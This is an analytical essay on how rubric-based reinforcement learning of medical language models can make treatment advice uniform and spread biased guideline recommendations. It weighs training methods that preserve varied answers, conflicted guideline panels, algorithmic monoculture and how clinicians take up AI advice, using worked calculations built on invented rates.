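Each tenfold reduction in the unsuitable answers takes roughly ten times as many updates, so a short training run might show only part of this drift. The equation also treats each outcome as something training can adjust independently, which is not true of real language models. In models of GRPO that resemble natural selection, the ratio between two equally rewarded answers stays the same.

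A small experiment in the paper shows that collapse can still happen. A program moved through a grid with two equally rewarded end points. It could reach one by 35 paths and the other by only 7. Under GRPO, it found both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Drug A could have a similar advantage if the model's training text contains more ways to justify it.

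Developers can also reintroduce a preference by breaking ties. In *ConRub-Med*, if all eight answers to a question receive the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs so that the model can keep learning. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if it prefers the same answer both times, that answer gets a training score of +1 and the other gets −1. Suppose the rubric rewards both drugs equally, but the judge slightly prefers drug A, perhaps because it learned the same guideline. If that preference is consistent, the drugs' training scores would differ by 2, about the same difference that the original drug A criterion creates after GRPO's division.

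### Balance within an answer and spread across answers

The developer could also award the 5 points for setting out both drugs and explaining what would favour each. An answer that only picks one would score 15 out of 20, whichever drug it picked. If 10% of the base model's answers are balanced in this way, the ideal model gives balanced answers 58% of the time at β = 0.1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.05. The remaining answers keep the 60–40 split.

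This produces a different kind of variety from a model that sometimes recommends drug A and sometimes drug B.

| Model's behaviour | One patient reads | 100 similar patients read |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends drug A | One recommendation | Drug A 100 times |
| Recommends drug A in 60% of answers and drug B in 40% | One recommendation, depending on chance | Drug A about 60 times and drug B about 40 times |
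| Always sets out both drugs | Both options and the reasons for each | Much the same balanced answer 100 times |

Balanced answers are highly uniform, but patients who read them can make different choices. Decision entropy cannot measure this because a balanced answer may not choose a drug. An evaluator who forced the model to pick one might find that it always picked drug A and miss that its ordinary answers left the choice open.

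When a model varies its recommendations, some patients avoid a biased first choice, but only by chance. Any method that preserves this variety therefore works best when the model also adapts its answers to the patient's circumstances.

Rewarding balanced answers also has weaknesses. A model can mention drug B dismissively and still recommend drug A, and a lenient judge may pass the answer. Some patients also want a recommendation after hearing the options. For them, the criterion would have to accept a recommendation based on their stated priorities.

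### Training methods that preserve spread

Soft Preference Learning changes the KL penalty itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that the penalty has two functions. It keeps the model's answers plausible under the base model, and it keeps them varied. Ordinary training controls both with β. Slocum and colleagues add a second coefficient, α, for variety, so that the ideal model gives an answer *y* with reward *r* a probability proportional to

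$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β restores the usual formula. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. If the base model gives both answers equal probability, ordinary training at β = 0.1 produces the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With α = 1, the ideal model can reproduce the 80–20 split, apart from the influence of the base model.

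That result relies on a reward learned from people's preferences, which a rubric's points do not record. An entropy bonus would also weaken the useful criteria. The next table applies the formula to the original drug A criterion and the criterion for checking kidney function, both worth 5 points. Each option counts as a single answer, β is still 0.1, and the base model is assumed to check kidney function half the time.

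| α | Share recommending drug A | Share checking kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 62% |
| 1 | 57% | 56% |

Raising α keeps the model's answers about drug A from becoming nearly unanimous, but the model then barely learns to make a necessary safety check. The formula treats a disputed choice and a clear duty the same when both carry the same number of points.

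Slocum and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off when they trained 7-billion-parameter models. Their method gave more varied answers at a given quality than sampling at a higher temperature. With 128 attempts allowed, it solved 10% more hard school mathematics problems than standard preference training, but standard training did better on easy and medium problems. Very high values of α lowered the quality of answers, and the best results came from settings well short of full proportionality.

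Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by how often its outcome appears among the sampled answers. The earlier group had 10 answers with drug A and 6 with drug B. If the rubric accepts both with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1/(10/16) = 1.6 for drug A and 1/(6/16) = 2.67 for drug B. The group average is 2, which is above drug A's reward and below drug B's, so training makes drug A less likely and drug B more likely until they are about even.

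*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on reasoning problems with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers each trained model could find.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal structures that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
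| Finding logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but a medical rubric would need changes before the method was safe to use. In theory, scaling makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. Under the original rubric, drug A (1.00) would have 57% of answers and drug B (0.75) would have 43%. If answers recommending an unsuitable drug still earned 0.50 for covering side effects, urgent symptoms and follow-up, the shares would become 44%, 33% and 22%, and more than a fifth of patients would get unsuitable advice. A developer would have to give such answers a reward of zero, whatever else they got right. The method also needs a judge to identify which treatment each answer recommends, and enough samples to estimate how common each treatment is. On the causal task, groups of four answers recovered only 17.6% of the valid solutions.

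A developer who knows the desired split of answers can train towards it directly. The earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which GRPO converged on the majority's opinion, also tested a corrected method called Team-GRPO. It credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward, which restores the credit for differing from the other answers. With two answers per question, Team-GRPO reduced the squared error relative to the human distribution from 0.20 to 0.08, while GRPO increased it. Larger groups helped GRPO, but its error was still about 0.18.

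For drug A, the target might be the split the panel expected or the split among independent clinicians, and a biased target would produce a biased model. Answer quality may also fall, which matters because a patient usually reads only one answer. In open-ended writing, Team-GRPO preserved far more distinct answers than GRPO, but its individual answers averaged 8.51, compared with 9.04 for GRPO.

### Who assigned the grade?

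The main objection to all these designs is that the panel that makes a recommendation usually also grades it. GRADE lets a panel lower the certainty of evidence for problems in the research, including suspected publication bias, but has no rating for the panel members' financial ties. If the panel in the example had called its recommendation strong, the drug A criterion would have kept its 5 points and the developer would not have accepted drug B, even though this was the recommendation that most needed the safeguards. The designs could even give a sponsor another reason to want a strong label, since it would influence models as well as doctors.

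Strong recommendations often rest on weak evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined a suite of national guidelines with 202 graded recommendations.

| Certainty of evidence | Strong recommendations | Conditional recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| High or moderate | 55 | 12 |
| Low or very low | 78 | 36 |
| No studies | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 151 | 51 |

Of the 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies at all. The share ranged from 6% to 100% across individual guidelines.

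Many of these labels may be justified. Three of the five guidelines at 100% dealt with emergencies, such as life-threatening bleeding during surgery, where GRADE can allow strong recommendations on poor evidence. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged 91 of 104 such mismatches appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. The value of a strong label therefore varies greatly with who assigned it. Neither set of figures measures whether panels with financial conflicts mislabel recommendations more often.

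A developer could ignore the strength label and weight criteria by certainty. In the national guidelines, weighting by strength would reduce the points for 51 of the 202 recommendations, while weighting by certainty would reduce them for 135. Weighting by certainty would reduce the points for a recommendation that a panel had wrongly called strong on weak evidence. It would also reduce them for giving vitamin K to the patient on warfarin with a bleed inside the skull, so it would need exceptions for emergencies. A biased panel might also overrate certainty, but outsiders can check that rating more easily because it refers to published studies.

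### Regrading, comparison and conflict flags

The most direct way to address the objection would be for people with no stake in the product to review the same evidence and assign their own grade. AI could make this cheaper. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that helps a specialist with each step of writing a guideline. Its developers tested it on 12 sets of material from eye-care guidelines by NICE, the British body that issues national guidance. The system drafted recommendations in about 38 minutes per question, and 92% were consistent with NICE's.

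That test was easier than regrading a conflicted guideline would be. At each step, the system received NICE's original material, so an early mistake could not affect later steps. Matching a transparent public body is also a different task from detecting where a panel went wrong. A model may grade too generously, as GPT-5.1 did with some of the hernia evidence. Even a perfect regrader would inherit any bias in industry-funded trials, and it couldn't use a trial that the sponsor never published.

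Comparing guidelines with each other takes less work than reviewing the evidence again. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. From 82 paired topics, it produced 731 patient scenarios in which the two editions gave different advice, for example on the first drug to try or the threshold for a diagnosis. A developer could compare guidelines the same way and accept more than one treatment where the guidelines disagree.

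Comparing guidelines from different countries is most useful for finding recommendations that deserve a closer look. A disagreement may reflect differences in drug prices, approvals or available tests rather than bias, and panels that agree may share a bias because they rely on the same trials and take money from the same companies.

A developer could also flag conflicts of interest for each criterion by recording the panel's and the society's ties to the maker of the recommended product. These flags would miss many conflicts because disclosures are incomplete. In fields where most guideline authors have ties, most recommendations would be flagged, so the flags would do little to distinguish between them.

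Automatically reducing the points for flagged criteria could harm patients when the panel was right. Suppose drug A is better for nearly everyone. At β = 0.1, cutting its criterion from 5 points to 1 would raise the share of answers recommending the worse drug from 5% to 26%. A flag doesn't show whether the panel was wrong. It would have marked both the American anaemia guideline of 2006 and the more cautious international one of 2012, because both had industry funding.

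The checks are more informative together. In the summer of 2006, a flag would have drawn attention to the American guideline's industry funding. A comparison would have shown that the FDA advised less aggressive treatment. An independent reviewer would have found the excess deaths in the 1996 trial and no trial showing a benefit to the heart. These findings would not have proved that the upper limit of 13 was wrong, but they would have justified treating the recommendation as weak until the new trials reported. A developer could then have accepted the FDA's more cautious advice as well, so that a model would not lose points for giving it.

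## Is uniform advice worse than varied human practice?

When doctors vary in how closely they follow guidelines, some resist biased recommendations and some fail to follow sound ones. A model that gives nearly everyone the same advice removes much of both kinds of departure. Whether patients gain or lose therefore depends on how many recommendations are biased and how well doctors could tell which ones. The calculations here compare the two effects using invented rates, so they don't estimate what any real model does.

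### One tilted recommendation

Suppose one million patients have the condition in the drug A example, the recommendation of drug A is tilted, and the drug causes one extra serious harm per 1,000 patients treated. Suppose also that patients take what the model recommends, and that training raises the share of answers recommending drug A from 60% to 94.8%, as the formula predicts at β = 0.1.

| Share taking drug A | Patients taking drug A | Extra serious harms |
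|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600,000 | 600 |
| 94.8% | 948,000 | 948 |

The panel made the mistake, and the model adds 348 harms by applying it to patients whose doctors would have chosen drug B. Varied practice still resulted in 600 harms.

By the same arithmetic, the model does less harm than doctors when the recommendation is sound. If drug B caused the extra harm, doctors who gave it to 40% of patients would cause 400 harms, and the model would cut that number to 52.

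### All recommendations together

Much of the variation in care does patients no good, which is the main argument for uniform advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where staff received advice from GPT-4o in 2024. They found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, most often an unsuitable drug, and a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the model's responses. The comparison favors the model because it had the clinician's note to work from and because most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to treat human variation as a safeguard in itself.

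To weigh the two effects, suppose that following a sound recommendation gives a patient one unit of benefit and following a tilted one costs one unit. Clinicians follow sound recommendations 70% of the time and tilted ones 40% of the time. A model's advice brings both figures to 95%. If *s* is the share of recommendations that are sound, the average change per patient is

$$s(0.95-0.70) - (1-s)(0.95-0.40) = 0.25s - 0.55(1-s)$$

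| Sound recommendations | Gain from sound advice | Loss from tilted advice | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055 | +0.17 |
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.150 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.220 | −0.07 |

The two effects cancel when about 31% of recommendations are tilted. That threshold moves a great deal with the clinicians' ability to detect a tilt:

| Clinicians follow sound recommendations | Clinicians follow tilted recommendations | Uniform advice does net harm if the tilted share exceeds |
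|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 31% |
| 85% | 20% | 12% |

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a tilted recommendation does twice as much harm as a sound one does good, the threshold falls from 31% to 19%. If the harm is half the benefit, perhaps because drug A is only slightly worse than drug B, the threshold rises to 48%.

The assumed rates of 70% and 40% are close to the rates at which the Dutch family doctors followed uncontroversial and controversial recommendations (68% and 35%). But many controversial recommendations must be sound, so doctors probably detect tilt less well than those figures suggest.

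The share of tilted recommendations is harder to estimate. Nejstgaard and colleagues' pooled estimate is that about 11 more of every 100 guidelines favour the product when there are conflicts of interest. If conflicts caused the whole difference and the independent panels were right, those 11 would be tilted. This figure is crude because it ignores bias from industry-funded trials and because the true effect of conflicts could be zero. Still, it is well under 31%, so on these assumptions uniform advice would do more good than harm on average.

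Uniform advice can be better than varied practice on average but worse for some recommendations. Suppose 70% of a guideline's recommendations are strong and the rest are weak, and that 5% of the strong ones and half of the weak ones are tilted. Uniform advice then contributes +0.147 units per patient on the strong recommendations and −0.045 on the weak ones. If the panel labelled its recommendations honestly, a developer would do better to reward only the strong ones and leave the choice of treatment unscored for the rest.

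### Sound advice that doesn't suit everyone

The calculation also counts every departure from a sound recommendation as a mistake. This is wrong by definition for weak recommendations, because the panel expects some patients to do better with the alternative.

Suppose that drug A is the better choice for 75 of 100 patients and drug B for the other 25. A model that recommends drug A 95% of the time, regardless of the patient, is right for an average of 72.5 patients. Doctors who give drug A to 70 patients chosen at random, and drug B to the rest, are right for an average of 60. If they choose those 70 patients as well as possible, they are right for 95. They do as well as the model if about 59 of the 75 patients suited to drug A receive it, compared with the 52 or 53 who would receive it by chance.

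Doctors therefore need only moderate skill at matching patients to drugs to do better than uniform advice here, even though the recommendation is sound. A model could also match patients to drugs, perhaps better than a busy doctor, but the drug A criterion does not reward it for doing so.

### What monoculture theory proves

Economists and computer scientists have studied shared advice as "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

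In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with its own evaluator it would often have got its own first choice.

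The theorem holds under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first ranks less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, although together they would hire better people if neither did. The result doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

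The loss arises because once one firm hires a candidate, the other can't. Most prescribing is different, since giving a drug to one patient leaves plenty for the next. If a shared model is right more often than the doctors it replaces, patients do better on average.

Doctors who all follow the same model make the same errors. Suppose 100 doctors face the same question, and each has an independent 80% chance of choosing the better drug. On average 80 choose it, and the number almost never falls below 65. If all 100 instead follow one model with an 85% chance of being right, the average rises to 85, but there is a 15% chance that all of them choose the worse drug.

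The hiring model does resemble one medical situation, in which drug A fails and the patient needs the best remaining option. A second doctor who uses the same model as the first will offer the next drug on the same list, while a doctor with an independent view may prefer a different one. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about a hiring committee filling two posts. Under their first condition, the committee should meet again and rank the candidates afresh before making the second hire. Extending this to drugs is an inference, and both doctors would also learn something from drug A's failure.

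Even in hiring, the welfare loss from shared advice may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on this loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models.

### Second opinions

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the people on the receiving end. Their concern is that the same person may get a bad outcome from every decision-maker, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure this as

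$$H = \frac{\text{observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails}}{\text{share expected if failures were independent}}$$

If two advisers each give wrong advice to 10% of patients and their errors are independent, 1% of patients get wrong advice from both. If the advisers fail the same patients, the share is 10%, ten times as high, so *H* is 10. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on shared data consistently failed the same people more often. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. A public rubric dataset is shared training data, so the first result is more relevant here, although the experiments did not involve medical advice or reinforcement learning.

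A patient who doubts a recommendation for drug A might consult a second doctor. If both doctors choose independently and each recommends drug A 60% of the time, 64% of these patients hear about drug B from at least one of them. If each doctor instead passes on an answer from a model trained on the drug A criterion, only about 10% hear about it. The patient may also take the doctors' agreement as confirmation, even though both answers come from the same five points in a rubric.

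*H* would barely reflect this problem, because it detects errors that fall on the same few people and a tilted recommendation reaches almost everyone. When each source recommends the tilted option 94.8% of the time, nearly everyone gets it from both even if the sources are independent, so *H* can't exceed 1.05.

Other measures of monoculture have a similar weakness. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had found that models agreed more than their accuracy would predict, but even independent models can do this when some questions are easier than others. If half the questions are easy, two independent models that get all of those right and 60% of the hard ones will both be right or both be wrong 76% of the time. A calculation from their overall accuracy of 80% predicts only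 68%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

This weakens the evidence that models share errors, but it also shows how an analysis can miss a shared error. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they included only OpenAI's models, and more as they added models from other companies, because the analysis attributes a habit to the question when all the models share it. If every model in a comparison had learned to recommend drug A, the analysis would class the choice between the drugs as an easy question. Researchers would need answers from clinicians, or from a model trained without the criterion, to detect the shared habit.

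### How many people take the advice

Many people already use AI for medical advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Some 22% use them for information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful.

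About 8 in 10 adults in a February poll had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI, according to AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). A doctor therefore has a chance to catch a biased AI recommendation before many patients act on it, provided that the doctor's own source is different from the AI's.

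Doctors increasingly use AI too. In early 2026, over 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used it professionally. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024.

OpenEvidence, the specialised medical tool that never changed its recommendation in Landon and colleagues' tests, accounts for a large part of this use. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the tool's monthly users among American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, which also notes that three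 of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. Doctors often asked about fields other than their own, where they are less likely to notice if the advice leans one way. About 70% of surgeons' queries, for example, were on non-surgical topics.

Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), an Italian newspaper article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenEvidence recently received more than 42 million questions in a month. If a third of those were about treatment, one company's product answered about 14 million treatment questions. The company depends on advertising and expects $400 million to $500 million from it this year. Avvenire adds that nobody claims advertisers choose the treatments. These figures show how many decisions a single biased criterion could affect, though not whether OpenEvidence trains on guideline-based rubrics.

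### How often advice changes care

There would be 948 harms in the example only if every patient took what the model recommends, but clinicians ignore much of the advice they get. In the Kenyan records, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits, made minor changes in 24%, and made major changes in 13%.

Clinicians were not noticeably more likely to ignore harmful advice than other advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, they appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly, or 58% in all. Some of these may have matched what the clinician already planned, so the 58% can't be compared directly with the 38% of visits in which anything changed. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result. The reviewers judged that 99% of the model's responses agreed with local guidelines, so most of the harmful recommendations must have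 been in responses that they judged to follow the guidelines.

Suppose the doctors in the example start with the 60–40 split and then hear the model's recommendation. The Kenyan clinicians fully adopted harmful advice 22% of the time. If the doctors switch at that rate when the model disagrees with them, extra harms rise from 600 to 676. At the 58% rate, extra harms rise to 803.

In a later experiment in the same clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but chance could explain the difference. Officers with AI were more likely to record an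 appropriate treatment plan, but their use of antibiotics and antimalarials did not measurably differ from the control group's. The advice probably had at most a modest effect on patients, good or bad.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious alert about the officer's notes. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. This is evidence that clinicians can't be relied on to filter advice well, at least in busy clinics without specialists at hand.

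If clinicians take up sound and tilted advice at the same reduced rate, the gains and losses shrink in proportion and the threshold stays at 31%. If they are more sceptical of tilted advice, the threshold rises. For instance, if they made half of the assumed move towards 95% on sound recommendations but only a quarter on tilted ones, uniform advice would do net harm only if more than 48% of recommendations were tilted.

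### Detecting the error

Variation among doctors produces information as well as treatment. When many patients receive each drug, researchers can compare how they fare. The precision of that comparison depends on *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share taking drug A. If serious harms are about equally common with both drugs, the number of patients needed grows as follows:

| Share taking drug A | Patients taking drug B, per million | Patients needed, relative to a 60–40 split |
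|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400,000 | 1 |
| 94.8% | 52,000 | 4.9 times as many |
| 99.6% | 4,000 | 60 times as many |

When doctors' habits decide who gets drug B, patients on the two drugs may be fairly similar. But if only 5% get drug B, many of them will have a special reason, such as an illness that rules out drug A, and this can also distort the comparison.

Randomised trials avoid the distortion, and they exposed the problem with the haemoglobin target. But a trial needs doctors and patients who consider both options reasonable. If every source they consult recommends drug A, fewer may agree to random assignment.

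One advantage of a model is that an auditor can ask it the same question 100 times before release and directly measure its preference for drug A, which nobody can do with 700,000 clinicians. Determining whether that preference is a mistake still requires evidence about patients.

### How quickly can a correction spread?

After a panel reverses a recommendation, each doctor has to hear about the change, accept it and alter a habit. The anaemia case suggests that this can be slow. Average haemoglobin kept rising for eight years after the 1996 trial, although the trial was a warning and not yet a reversal.

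A developer can act faster. Tools that search the web or current guidelines when they answer can find the new recommendation without retraining. A new standing instruction can also shift advice for every user at once; GPT-4's advice shifted when Flory and colleagues told it to minimise biopsies. Neither method removes the preference that training created, which may resurface when a question is phrased in an unexpected way. To remove it, the developer has to find and replace every criterion derived from the old recommendation, retrain the model and persuade users to adopt the new version. A hospital may keep an older model for years, and a developer cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

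Fast correction has to make up for the extra harm done before anyone finds the error. Suppose one million new patients face the tilted recommendation each year. After the reversal, doctors' use of drug A halves every two years, while the developer replaces the model after six months with a version that doesn't recommend the drug.

| | Harms per year before the reversal | Total harms after it |
|---|---|---|
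| Doctors | 600 | About 1,730 |
| Model | 948 | 474 |

The model prevents about 1,260 harms after the panel reverses its recommendation but adds 348 in each year before that. Overall, it does less harm than the doctors if the panel corrects its error within about three and a half years. The haemoglobin limit of 13 g/dL lasted less than a year and a half, so under these assumptions a model would have done less harm than the doctors. It would do more harm if an error took a decade to find, and uniform advice makes such delays more likely.

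The result of retraining also depends on which model the developer starts from. Suppose the new rubric gives 5 points for recommending drug B first. If the developer continues from the trained model and measures the KL penalty against it, the ideal share recommending drug A at β = 0.1 falls from 94.8% to 60%, the same as before any rubric training. If the developer starts again from the base model, the share falls to 11%. Shifting the trained model toward drug B is even harder if the first round used a weak penalty, because when 99.6% of answers recommend drug A, only about 3% of groups of eight contain an answer with drug B for GRPO to reinforce.
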